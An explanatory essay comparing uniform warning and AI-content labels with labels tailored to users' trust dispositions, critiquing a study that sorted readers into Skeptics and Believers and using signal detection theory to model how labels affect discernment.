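# Adaptive trust indicators versus uniform warning labels on web platforms

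## Trust indicators, warning labels and what they are meant to change

A trust indicator is any cue that a website or app shows with a piece of content to help people judge its origin, accuracy or source. Examples include the word "False" across a post, a small tag on an AI-made video, a reliability score beside a newspaper's name and a correcting note written by other users. A warning label is a trust indicator that marks an item as false, disputed or misleading. An AI label marks an item as made or altered with artificial intelligence, whether or not it is true. AI labels are newer. They spread after image generators made it easy to create convincing pictures of events that never happened, and legislators have since begun to require them.

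Hartwig, Doell and Reuter (2024), in *The Landscape of User-Centered Misinformation Interventions*, reviewed 163 studies of digital measures that act on users directly rather than only behind the scenes. They classified the measures by design (nine kinds, from bare labels to full corrections), by whether the user has to do anything, and by when the measure can reach the user (five points in time). A platform that shows everyone the same label makes these choices once. Some researchers want platforms to make them separately for different people, and whether that is a good idea depends first on what the label is supposed to tell people.

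### True, AI-made, traceable, reliable

Suppose a river floods a town overnight. The local newspaper publishes an accurate report but has no photograph, so an editor uses an image generator to make a realistic picture of the submerged bridge. A reader posts the story to a social network, with the picture on top.

Whether a claim is true and whether AI made the item are separate questions. Suppose a post correctly reports that a river flooded, in text written without AI, and illustrates it with an AI-generated picture. A fact-checker would pass the story, so a warning label reading "False" would be a mistake, but an AI label on the picture would be accurate. If someone instead attached a genuine photograph of an old flood to an invented report of a new one, the post would deserve a warning label and no AI label.

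Provenance is the recorded history of a file, and the main technical standard for it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or program that follows the standard attaches a signed record, called a Content Credential, of where the file came from, how it was edited and whether an AI system made any of the edits. Later tampering breaks the cryptographic match between the record and the file. The coalition says that provenance alone "cannot tell you whether the digital content is true, accurate or factual". A missing record also proves little, because attaching one is optional and people can remove it.

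Some consumer products already display this information. YouTube labels videos "Captured with a camera" when secure metadata confirm their origin, and Google Photos has a "How this was made" section that lists the companies that signed a file's record. A credential for the flood picture could show that it came from a particular company's image generator, but it would contain no information about the river.

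Finally, a source rating summarises a publisher's record over many stories. If the local paper has a high score, a reader who knows this has some reason to believe its story about the flood. That reason is only statistical, because careful newspapers make errors and careless ones still print plenty of true stories.

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) make a related distinction between process labels, which explain how someone made an item, and harm labels, which warn that it could mislead. Process labels apply to a lot of harmless material, so the researchers suggest that these labels can reasonably inform people without changing their behavior, whereas harm labels should reduce both belief in the item and its spread.

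Readers can mistake one of these verdicts for another. In *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, Forstner, Lysova and colleagues had 202 people in Britain and the United States choose and read articles on a mock news site. Some saw no labels, and others saw one of three provenance labels on the cover images: a simplified C2PA label, a colour letter grade or a black-and-white letter grade. When asked what the label stood for, 44% of those who had seen one ticked "how trustworthy the article is", although the label concerned only the image. All three labels raised trust in the articles, but trust in the images did not change significantly.

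Those labels were favourable (every letter grade was an "A"), so the error benefited the articles. It would probably hurt the flood story, because a reader who saw "AI-generated" on the post might conclude that no flood had happened. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research that found a similar error with headlines. People rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true, because they assumed that AI had fabricated the whole story.

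### Who gets which label

A uniform label has the same wording, look and timing for every user. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* describes one such label, a single format for all photorealistic AI content. It appears directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on Shorts, so its position depends on the type of video, not the viewer.

A tailored indicator has a form chosen to suit the known characteristics of a group or an individual. Suppose the social network has asked its users how much they trust news in general. Users who trust nearly everything might see the flood story with the message "This is not a photograph of the flood. AI made this picture." Users who trust almost nothing might see "AI made this picture. Two other newspapers confirm the flood." Both messages are accurate, and each addresses the mistake its readers are more likely to make.

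An adaptive indicator is a tailored one that keeps changing as the system learns from the user's behaviour. The network might start a distrustful user on the longer message, detect over some weeks that she never opens the confirming reports, and begin to include a sentence from one of them in the label itself. A user-chosen indicator lets the reader decide how much to see. A settings page might offer an icon, a full sentence or the complete provenance record, and the system would not need to infer the reader's preferences or level of trust.

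Uniform labels need no information about the user. Tailoring needs a measurement good enough to sort people. Adaptation also needs a continuing stream of data and a definition of success for the system to optimize for. A poor definition could do real damage, because the system would optimize for it with every user.

### Five things a label might change

Researchers have measured success in several ways, and a label can do well on one measure and badly on another.

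Perceived authenticity is whether the reader thinks the item itself is genuine, for example that a picture of a flooded river is a real photograph. Belief is whether the reader accepts the claim that the river flooded. Persuasion is a change in attitude, as when a reader of the story comes to favour more spending on flood defences. It need not follow belief, since someone can accept every fact in an article and keep the same attitude, or be swayed by a picture they know to be artificial. Sharing intention is what people in a study say they would share. Observed behaviour is what they actually click, share or skip.

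A good AI label on the flood story would therefore lower readers' confidence that the picture is authentic without changing their belief that the flood happened. Researchers could not tell whether the label had this effect if they asked only one general question, such as "How much do you trust this post?"

The second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues illustrates how much a label's effect can differ between outcomes. Each of 4,356 Americans saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image, with or without a label. Participants answered questions about engagement, did an unrelated task to draw their attention away from the post, and then answered questions about belief. On average, the labels lowered the credibility of the image by 0.34 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely answers vary), belief in the post's claim by 0.25 and stated willingness to share by 0.11.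 They had no statistically detectable effect on willingness to comment. These results would be a modest success for a company that wanted to change belief, but less of one for a company that wanted to slow the spread of such posts. The sharing figure also comes from a questionnaire, where passing on a false post has no consequences and friends don't see it.

Figures from live platforms have the opposite weakness, because they record what huge numbers of users did but very little about what they thought. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) gives counts for 29 days in October 2024. On Facebook, the company's "AI info" label appeared over 380 billion times, and users clicked on it or took some other action over 26 million times, or about seven actions for every 100,000 appearances. On Instagram, it appeared over a trillion times and drew over 60 million actions, or about six per 100,000. Meta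 counts an appearance whenever the label loads on a screen, so the figures don't show how often anyone read it. A user may also read and understand the label but have no reason to click.

Still, the numbers are a reason for caution about putting the important part of a message behind a click. Even in the study by Forstner and colleagues, which focused on the labels, only 2% to 6% clicked for an explanation, depending on the label.

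### Discernment and general scepticism

Lower belief is not always an improvement, because people may come to believe true content less as well as false content. This is general scepticism. It differs from discernment, which is how well a person tells true content from false, however much they believe overall.

A hypothetical reader sees ten true stories and ten false ones. Without labels, she believes eight of the true stories and four of the false ones. The table compares two imaginary labels and defines discernment as the share of true stories she believes minus the share of false stories she believes.

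| | True stories believed | False stories believed | Discernment | Belief overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40 points | 60% |
| Label A | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 70 points | 45% |
| Label B | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 40 points | 30% |

Both labels save her from three false stories. Label A does it by improving her judgement. Label B makes her more suspicious of everything, and she pays for the three falsehoods she now rejects with three truths she no longer believes. She judged 14 of the 20 stories correctly before Label B, and she judges 14 correctly after it. (The subtraction is a rough measure, and signal-detection theory offers a more exact way to separate the two quantities.)

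A study that shows people only false items cannot distinguish Label A from Label B, because the two differ only in the column for true stories. In the study described above, Wittenberg and colleagues used only images that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. The fall in belief was therefore welcome in each case, but the experiment did not test how the same labels would affect belief in an accurate story with an artificial picture.

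The same calculation applies to individual readers. If two readers each see ten true stories and ten false ones, one might believe nine of the true stories and eight of the false, while the other believes two of the true and one of the false. Both have a discernment of only ten percentage points, but nearly all of the first reader's errors are false stories believed, and nearly all of the second's are true stories disbelieved.

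### What the platforms show in late 2026

Under rules Meta changed on 2 December 2026, realistic AI-generated images, video and audio on Facebook and Instagram must carry a label, and Meta limits the reach of unlabeled items, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*. Obviously unreal content and minimally edited images are exempt. According to EconoTimes' *Meta Cuts Recommendation Reach for Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* (2026), the label reads "AI content", and the requirement is new for still images. The flood picture would therefore need a label, however accurate the story beneath it. Meta's systems for detecting undisclosed AI material can make mistakes. Creators may ask for a review, as Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*.

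When AI has only modified an item, the rules Meta published earlier in the year put that information in a menu rather than on the post. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* describes a label for whole accounts, an "AI-generated profile" tag for those that feature an artificial person.

YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic AI content, and since May 2026 it has applied the label itself when its systems detect significant photorealistic use of AI that the creator has not disclosed. For animated, unrealistic or slightly altered videos, the disclosure appears in the expanded description. YouTube says that a label alone does not affect recommendations. Meta penalises missing labels, so a difference in shares between labelled and unlabelled posts on its platforms might come from the label or from the reach lost to the penalty.

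TikTok uses creators' declarations, automatic detection and C2PA records to label AI-generated videos. In *More ways to spot, shape and understand AI-generated content* (2025), TikTok reported that these methods had helped it label over 1.3 billion videos, and that its labels now show whether the tag came from the creator, TikTok's detection or one of its AI tools. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that, in November 2026, X was testing automatic tags for posts that may be AI-generated.

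A label that one platform shows to all its users can be missing on another. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for news, describes a March 2026 test by the publication Indicator in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own generator as AI-made, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

None of these companies' descriptions of their AI labels mentions choosing the label by the viewer's disposition, meaning a lasting tendency such as general trust or scepticism. By those accounts, a very trusting reader and a very sceptical one see the same label on the flood picture. Meta does note that the name of its AI label on advertisements may differ by region, but that tailors the label to place, not outlook. TikTok has tested a control that lets people adjust how much AI content appears in their feed, but it doesn't change the labels.

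## The proposal to adapt indicators to sceptical and trusting users

In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl argue that websites should fit trust indicators to the user's disposition instead of showing everyone the same label. The large platforms, by their own accounts, do not choose AI labels according to the reader's outlook. Most of the paper, a short poster for a web science conference, is about whether people can recognise news written by a language model. The proposal, called "persona-aware design", takes up one paragraph near the end. A persona is a type of user that researchers define by grouping people who answer or behave alike. Loth and colleagues found two, "Skeptics" and "Believers", and based their proposal on them.

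### Separate scales for source and authenticity

The researchers built a website, JudgeGPT, to collect the data. Visitors answer questions about their age, education, political orientation and familiarity with AI, then read a series of short news texts. For each text, they use sliders from 0 to 100 to rate its source (certainly machine to certainly human), its authenticity (certainly fake to certainly legitimate) and how well they know the topic.

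With separate sliders, a participant can rate an accurate, AI-written flood report at 10 for source and 90 for authenticity, which a single real-or-fake question would not allow.

A companion program, RogueGPT, produced the machine-written texts with six language models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B, and Google's Gemma 7B. All of them were old by 2026. The texts included true and false stories. Human-written texts came from established news outlets and databases of known misinformation, but made up only about 2% of the set because the researchers mainly wanted to compare the models. The researchers report 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, 68% of them university-educated and 74% European.

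### The five findings

Participants could not tell machine-written text from human-written text. The average source scores for the two differed by only 0.04 standard deviations (t(2316) = 0.87, p = .38), and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

Average scores on the source scale differed little between the six models that wrote the texts. With the scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the averages all lay between 0.44 and 0.55. An analysis of variance, which tests whether several averages differ by more than chance would explain, found no significant difference (F(5, 2349) = 1.92, p = .09).

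People who said they were familiar with fake news judged more accurately. The correlation was .35 for source and .29 for authenticity (both p < .001). Loth and colleagues call this "domain expertise", although they measured it by asking people how familiar they were. The correlation between political extremity and accuracy was weak and not significant (r = −.10, p = .12).

The fourth finding is a pair of user personas. Skeptics gave everything low trust scores, regardless of who or what wrote it, and Believers gave everything high scores.

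Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". Loth and colleagues argue that any training in spotting false news should therefore be short. They also conclude that platforms should rely on provenance records instead of users' intuition, because participants failed to detect machine-written text. The proposal for adaptive indicators is based only on the personas.

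### How an algorithm produced Skeptics and Believers

The k-means algorithm divides data into k groups, where the researcher chooses k. Loth and colleagues applied it to each participant's average scores, with k = 2. The algorithm places two centres among the participants, assigns everyone to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group.

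Suppose six people have average authenticity scores of 30, 40, 48, 52, 60 and 70. K-means puts the people at 30, 40 and 48 in one group and those at 52, 60 and 70 in the other. The person at 48 is then labelled a Skeptic and the person at 52 a Believer, although their scores are much closer to each other than to 30 or 70.

Loth and colleagues chose two groups because that number gave the highest silhouette coefficient, a measure of how well groups separate. For each person, let *a* be the average distance to the other members of the same group and *b* the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The person's silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, and the coefficient is the average over everybody. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when many people are near the border between groups. The study's coefficient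 was .41. The calculation needs at least two groups, so this method could not have led the researchers to conclude that there was only one.

K-means will also divide people who form no groups. In *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026), Pinto, Marques and Lopez simulated 2,000 people with six correlated traits, all drawn from one continuous distribution. K-means did best with k = 2 and made the same split every time, with a silhouette of about .26. A variant that compares the shape of people's profiles instead of their overall level reached about .46. When they simulated five distinct groups, the silhouette was about .82.

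Those figures are only a rough guide to the .41, because the silhouette coefficient depends on how many variables go into it. With a single trait it can be higher still. For example, splitting a normal distribution into two groups at its mean gives a silhouette of about .55. A result of .41 is therefore compatible with a population in which most people are near the middle and there are no distinct types.

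A score below .5, the conventional threshold for reliable groups, doesn't rule out types either. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle, 2022) showed with simulations that real groups can fall below this threshold when they overlap. The paper recommends methods that give each person a degree of membership in each group. These methods would classify the person at 48 as roughly half Skeptic and half Believer, and a platform could reserve its special labels for clearer cases.

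*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) studied a different kind of trust, trust in AI, with a different method and found more types. It used latent profile analysis, which models a population as a mixture of overlapping distributions, and identified six profiles that reappeared in a second sample. One of the large profiles, "Moderate Trusters", does not fit a division between Skeptics and Believers.

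### From two personas to two labels

Loth and colleagues write that the two response strategies imply that "uniform interventions will be suboptimal". That is a big step from a pattern in slider scores. Set out in full, the argument for tailoring needs five premises:

1. Users differ in disposition.
2. The differences are stable and measurable.
3. Different users do best with different indicators.
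4. A platform can match users to the indicators that suit them.
5. The gain from matching exceeds its cost.

If all five premises hold, a platform should tailor its indicators. The premise that different users do best with different indicators is easily confused with the weaker claim that users respond differently to the same indicator. The table illustrates the difference with two imaginary labels, X and Y, and a population that is half Skeptics and half Believers. The figures are percentage-point gains in discernment.

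| | Skeptics | Believers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees X | 2 | 12 | 7 |
| Everyone sees Y | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Skeptics see Y, Believers see X | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| The same, with one user in five in the wrong group | 6.8 | 10.8 | 8.8 |

Tailoring adds three points here because Y is better for Skeptics and X is better for Believers. If X improved Skeptics' discernment by 9 points instead of 2, it would be the better label for both groups, even though they would still respond to it differently (9 points against 12). The platform should then show X to everyone, because sorting users would bring no further improvement.

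The last row shows why the matching has to be accurate. If the platform puts one user in five in the wrong group, the advantage over a uniform label falls from 3 points to 1.8. If it sorts users no better than chance, the advantage disappears. Any advantage that remains has to justify collecting the data, maintaining several versions of each label, and any confusion or resentment when two people see different labels on the same post.

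### How far the data reach

JudgeGPT gives some support to the premise that users differ, since participants' average scores varied. It gives much less support to the claim that these differences are stable, because the researchers did not retest the same people later. The finding about fatigue is also a reason for doubt. Participants moved towards "fake" as a session went on, so the same person could look like a Believer after ten texts and a Skeptic after forty.

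Feedback may have had a similar effect. According to Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *JudgeGPT* repository (2026), the site tells participants after every answer whether a person or a machine wrote the text, which model was used if it was a machine, and whether they judged correctly. If this feature was running during the study, anyone who stayed for a while would have noticed that nearly everything came from a machine. Low source scores would then be a sensible response to the feedback rather than evidence of a suspicious temperament.

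Few of the texts were written by humans. If judgments followed the same proportions as the texts, only about 46 of the 2,318 concerned human writing. Comparing these with the more than 2,200 others leaves a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations either way, so the study could easily have missed a modest ability to recognise human writing. On the same assumption, at most about 46 of the 1,054 participants judged any human-written text. The study therefore could not test whether the rest distrusted content "regardless of origin", as Skeptics are described as doing.

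Loth and colleagues don't report how well each persona separated true stories from false ones. Skeptics might be better than Believers at telling them apart, or they might just be more sceptical of all stories. A platform would need to know which, because Skeptics who mostly reject false stories may need no help.

The study provides no evidence on whether different users do best with different indicators, because its participants saw plain text without labels, scores or badges. Support for that premise has to come from experiments that compare tailored warnings with uniform ones, which a few other teams have run.

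JudgeGPT measured people's dispositions by asking them to rate texts on sliders. A social network usually has no such ratings, so to match indicators to users it would have to run a survey or infer disposition from clicks and shares. The study did not test whether either method would sort people into the same two groups, and it did not measure any of the drawbacks of adapting indicators.

### Counts that do not fit together

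*Can Humans Tell?* also contains figures that cannot all be right. Loth and colleagues report 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people, an average of 2.2 each, but they also report that each participant judged between 5 and 87 texts, with a median of 12. If everyone had judged at least five texts, there would be at least 5,270 judgments, and a median of 12 would raise that minimum to 8,959.

One possible explanation is that the 1,054 includes many people who signed up but judged few or no texts, while the per-person figures describe a smaller group. With the reported quartiles of 6 and 22 texts, 2,318 judgments would be enough for only a little over 200 people. The result for political extremity also suggests a smaller sample. Across 1,054 people, a correlation of −.10 would have a p-value of about .001, but the reported p-value is .12, which fits about 240 people.

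The discrepancy matters a great deal for the personas because an average of two ratings is mostly noise. The confidence intervals in a later paper from the same project imply that single source scores scatter by about 30 points on the 100-point scale. If all participants had the same disposition and this scatter came only from the texts and chance, about a third of them would still have an average more than 20 points from the middle after two texts. K-means would still sort them into Skeptics and Believers. After 12 texts, only about 2% would be that far from the middle, so the clusters would be considerably more meaningful if the median was 12 texts.

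Other statistics have smaller problems. The analysis of the six models implies 2,355 judgments of machine-written text, more than the reported total for all texts. The effect size of 0.04 matches a t of 0.87 if the two groups are about equal in size, but with 46 judgments in one group and the rest in the other, it would normally be about 0.13. That is still small, but the discrepancy suggests that the published description of the data is wrong somewhere.

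### Related studies from the same project

In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) analyzed 918 evaluations by 154 people and sorted the participants into three groups instead of two. Skeptical judges tended to rate texts as machine-made and fake, trusting judges tended to rate them as human and legitimate, and variable judges followed no consistent pattern. The researchers suggest that the variable judges may have been uncertain. The two-group version classifies these people as either Skeptics or Believers, so a platform that followed it would give them a label designed for someone with a settled outlook.

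In that paper Loth and colleagues come closer to claiming that personas need different treatment. They write that trusting judges are particularly vulnerable to GPT-4's fluent prose, that skeptical judges are relatively immune, and that interventions should therefore target cognitive profiles. They give no figures for the difference between the groups. Even if skeptical judges are fooled less often, they may not be better at detection, since a person who calls every text machine-made will also be right about GPT-4's. Knowing who is fooled by a model also would not show which label would help.

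The two papers report the same correlations to two decimal places (.35, .29 and −.10), which would be a remarkable coincidence in separate samples, so they do not independently confirm each other. Their results for the models differ, however. In the 154-person study, GPT-4 was by far the most human-sounding, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 meant definitely human, while the next model scored 0.44. *Can Humans Tell?* found that no model stood out.

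*Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports on the same platform, with 504 participants and 2,438 judgments, or about 4.8 each. *Can Humans Tell?* had fewer judgments from more than twice as many people. The table of models in *Interrupting the Chain* covers 2,355 judgments, exactly the number implied by the earlier analysis, but its six models include Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and not GPT-4. If the earlier analysis used the same six, that would explain why GPT-4 did not stand out in it.

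The later paper also contradicts the finding about expertise. People who were more familiar with fake news were more suspicious that a machine had written the text (r = .20), but their familiarity had almost no correlation with accuracy (r between −.12 and .12). *Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) likewise describes the association with accuracy as negligible. In a summary of his dissertation, *The Indistinguishability Threshold* (2026), Loth reports that detection of AI-written news is close to chance whatever a person's age or digital literacy. These results fit general scepticism better than discernment, which makes it harder to assume that sceptical users are the expert ones.

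*Interrupting the Chain* suggests that users' circumstances may affect their judgment as well as their character. Participants judged a text's truth correctly 74.1% of the time when they took longer than the median of 34 seconds, and 67.3% of the time when they answered faster. Accuracy on fake news fell from 71.2% in the first ten responses to 60.9% in responses 21 to 30. In *Can Humans Tell?*, the decline came later, after about 30 texts. *Interrupting the Chain* calls both of its patterns exploratory because the analysis did not separate changes within a person from differences between people, and participants who answered 30 texts may differ from those who stopped at ten. If haste and tiredness do impair judgment, a platform might do better to respond to a user's current state than to assign the user a type.

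Loth and colleagues then propose short pauses before resharing, limits on how quickly misinformation fills a feed, provenance records and exercises in judging one's own confidence, among other measures. They present these as "plausible, testable directions rather than validated countermeasures", and they do not test persona-aware labels. Loth's dissertation summary also recommends provenance and inoculation, which prepares people for manipulation before they encounter it.

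After *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth and colleagues planned to use a browser extension to follow a more diverse group of people over time, with a balanced mix of human and machine-written texts. Repeated measurements could show whether Skeptics remain Skeptics from one month to the next. To find out whether Skeptics and Believers need different indicators, the researchers would also have to randomly assign different indicators to people within each group.

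## What a user's disposition is and how it can be measured

A disposition is a lasting tendency in how a person judges content. Someone with a trusting disposition, for example, believes most of what she reads, regardless of the subject or the week. Loth and colleagues try to sort people by this tendency into Skeptics and Believers. To choose labels by disposition, a platform would have to distinguish it from several other things that can produce the same answers in a study.

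A reader who rejects a false flood report may have the skill to notice that the river in the story doesn't run through the town, or she may reject nearly everything. A researcher can't tell which from her verdict on one post.

Political identity also matters. In *Truth sensitivity and partisan bias in responses to misinformation*, Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023) examined people's tendency to accept claims more readily when the claims suit their own side. If a Republican sees only stories that flatter Democrats and rejects them all, this bias can look like general scepticism. Showing him stories that flatter Republicans as well would help distinguish the two.

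Attitude to AI is also a lasting tendency, but it is narrower than general trust. A reader who trusts her newspaper but dislikes AI might believe the flood story when it has no label and reject it once she learns that AI made the picture. A survey of general trust would class her as trusting and not predict this reaction.

Fatigue, by contrast, is temporary. In *Using Signal Detection Theory to Better Understand Cognitive Fatigue*, people did four runs of memory tasks and reported how tired they felt. The more fatigue they reported, the more evidence they needed before answering "yes". The tasks didn't involve news, though, and mental strain doesn't always have this effect. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026), 634 people, mostly Chilean university students, judged 32 headlines about COVID-19.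 Having to keep a five-digit number in mind for half of the headlines made no detectable difference to how readily they believed them. The headlines may have been too easy for the extra load to matter, since participants believed only about 9% of the false ones.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to measure skill separately from readiness to believe. They developed it for experiments on perception, where a cautious listener and a hard-of-hearing one may both fail to report a faint tone.

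When applied to posts, the theory assumes that each one gives the reader some amount of evidence that it is true. True posts give more evidence on average, but some false posts give more than some true ones. The reader believes every post whose evidence exceeds a personal threshold, which is higher for sceptical readers than for trusting ones. Sensitivity, written d′, represents the reader's skill at telling true posts from false ones. It is the distance between the average evidence for true posts and the average for false ones, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, the reader can't tell them apart.

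Researchers can calculate both from H, the share of true posts a person believes, and F, the share of false posts she believes.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The threshold c is measured from the point halfway between the two averages. It is positive for people who lean towards disbelief and negative for those who lean towards belief. These formulas assume that the evidence for true posts and the evidence for false ones follow normal curves of equal width. Puebla and colleagues point out that researchers cannot check this assumption if participants answer only "true" or "false".

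*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third quantity, myside bias, which is the gap between a person's thresholds for claims that contradict her views and claims that support them. The three can vary separately. According to *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* (Gawronski, Nahon and Ng), people who reflect more are better at telling true from false, but their thresholds are no higher. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng therefore recommend finding out why people accept falsehoods before choosing a remedy. This supports fitting the remedy to the problem, which may differ between topics or between believing and sharing. It supports showing users different labels only if the problem also differs between users.

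### What a warning does to a trusting user and a sceptic

Suppose half the posts in a feed are true, and two users have the same sensitivity, d′ = 1. For both, the evidence averages 0 for false posts and 1 for true ones. The best threshold is 0.5, at which a user would judge 69.1% of posts correctly.

The trusting user, with a threshold of −0.5, believes 93.3% of the true posts and 69.1% of the false ones. The sceptic, with a threshold of 1.5, believes 30.9% of the true posts and 6.7% of the false ones. Both are right 62.1% of the time.

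Suppose the platform now shows both users a general warning, such as "Some posts on this site are false." The warning contains no information about any particular post, so we can assume it raises both users' thresholds by 0.5 without changing their sensitivity. The trusting user's accuracy rises to 67.1%, because she newly rejects more false posts than true ones. The sceptic's accuracy falls to 56.8%, because he already rejected nearly all the false posts and most of the posts he newly rejects are true.

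An accurate label on each false post works differently. If it lowers the evidence for those posts by 1 and does not affect the true ones, the trusting user rises to 81.2% and the sceptic to 65.1%. The table also includes two other policies. In one, the sceptic sees a reassuring message that lowers his threshold by 0.5. In the other, the platform also marks true posts as confirmed, which raises the evidence for each by 1.

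| Share of posts judged correctly | Trusting user | Sceptic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 62.1% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| General warning for both | 67.1% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| General warning for her, reassurance for him | 67.1% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Accurate label on false posts, for both | 81.2% | 65.1% | 73.2% |
| Accurate labels on false and true posts, for both | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

The general message does slightly more harm than good unless it is tailored. But the accurate uniform label does better than the tailored messages, and the platform can show it without knowing anything about either user. Even a label half as strong would bring the average to 68.0%. The case for tailoring is therefore stronger for vague cues, which change how readily a person believes what they see, than for accurate labels on particular items.

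Even with accurate labels, there is some case for tailoring. The sceptic gains only three points from labels on false posts, because he mostly errs by rejecting true posts. If the platform showed only confirmations of true posts, he would reach 81.2% and the trusting user 65.1%. A platform with room for one kind of label could reasonably choose it according to the user's disposition. In practice, though, it would have difficulty confirming most true posts.

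The example also depends on the mix of posts. If nine posts in ten were true, and both kinds of error were equally bad, the general warning would hurt both users. The trusting user's accuracy would fall from 87.1% to 80.7%, and the sceptic's from 37.1% to 24.1%.

### Real readers and real warnings

*A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, 2025) found a similar pattern in two groups of readers. In the study, 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries rated ten true articles about South Africa and ten false versions written by GPT-4o, on a scale from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true). The South Africans gave higher ratings overall (3.45 against 3.04). Their ratings were more accurate for true articles, with an average error of 40% of the maximum against 52%, but less accurate for false ones (62% against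 55%). Across all articles, the two groups' errors were almost equal, at 51% and 53%. The South Africans also followed the country's news far more closely, so trust may not explain the whole difference.

Many people seem to be closer to the sceptic than to the trusting user, at least in experiments. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) tested 274 Americans on 80 political headlines, half of them true. On average, they believed 28% of the false headlines and only 46% of the true ones. A general warning would have suited them poorly. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* also disputes the idea that people hold inaccurate beliefs mainly because they are gullible to false information.

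There is also evidence that general measures can make people more suspicious of information in general. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Belief in falsehoods fell, but scepticism rose.

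General measures such as inoculation, which can take the form of games or videos, can also improve skill. A reanalysis of eight studies had suggested that the games only raised players' thresholds. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, then combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier result. If training does increase d′, it can help both trusting and sceptical users, although it is no more specific to a particular post than the warning in the example.

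### Which traits go with liking warning tags

Kaufman, Broukhim and Haupt (2024), in *WARNING This Contains Misinformation*, looked for traits that a platform could use to personalise its warnings. They surveyed 132 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and 112 undergraduates at an American university. Participants saw an example warning tag from X and rated their agreement with nine statements about what they do or think when they see one, such as that they usually ignore the tag, become less likely to share the post, or appreciate the platform's attempt to warn them. Each person's average rating, with the statement about ignoring tags reversed, measured how favourably they regarded the tags.

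The table gives the correlations with this average. Need for closure is a dislike of ambiguity and a wish for definite answers.

| Trait | Students | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | .40 | not measured |
| Agreeableness | .29 | not measured |
| Conservative politics | −.36 | not significant |
| Trust in medical scientists | .27 | not significant |
| Trust in religious leaders | −.20 | not significant |
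| Conscientiousness | .19 | −.16 |
| Need for closure | not significant | .45 |

The two samples gave different results for all five traits in the table that Kaufman and colleagues measured in both. Conscientious students liked the tags more than other students did, while conscientious crowdworkers liked them less than other crowdworkers did. Need for closure was by far the best predictor among the crowdworkers but useless among the students. A platform that based its rules on one group would have made mistakes with the other.

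The results agree better when the analysis includes all the traits at once. In that analysis, liberals and people who trusted medical scientists had more favourable attitudes in both samples. It explained 38% of the variation in attitudes among students and 37% among crowdworkers. The published version of *WARNING This Contains Misinformation* (2025) combined the samples and again linked attitudes to politics and trust in medical scientists, and also to need for closure.

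The result for closure is questionable, though, because crowdworkers with a high need for closure agreed more with all nine statements, including "I usually ignore the tag" (r = .40). It is hard to ignore a warning and also be influenced by it in the ways the other statements describe. Some of these participants may have tended to agree with whatever they read, which would raise their scores on both questionnaires. The nine ratings were also less consistent with one another among crowdworkers than among students.

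Kaufman and colleagues suggest several designs tailored to these traits. People who reflect little might see a question before they share a tagged post, and people who trust religious leaders might see an appeal to moral responsibility. The study didn't test these designs or measure belief in a post with and without a tag. A person who resents tags may still believe a tagged post less, while one who welcomes them may gain nothing because they would have rejected the post anyway. Researchers have to show a warning to some people and not to others to learn whether a trait such as trust in fact-checkers changes its effect.

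### Asking people

Standard personality questionnaires are the simplest way to measure disposition, but they are poor at finding people's thresholds. Hubeny and colleagues gave participants 15 of them, covering traits such as conscientiousness, self-esteem and intellectual humility. They then repeated the study with 222 people, mostly British, and 80 statements about COVID-19 vaccines. In both studies, people with low thresholds believed more falsehoods, as one would expect. None of the 15 traits predicted the threshold in both studies, and neither did political orientation, age, gender, education or social media use.

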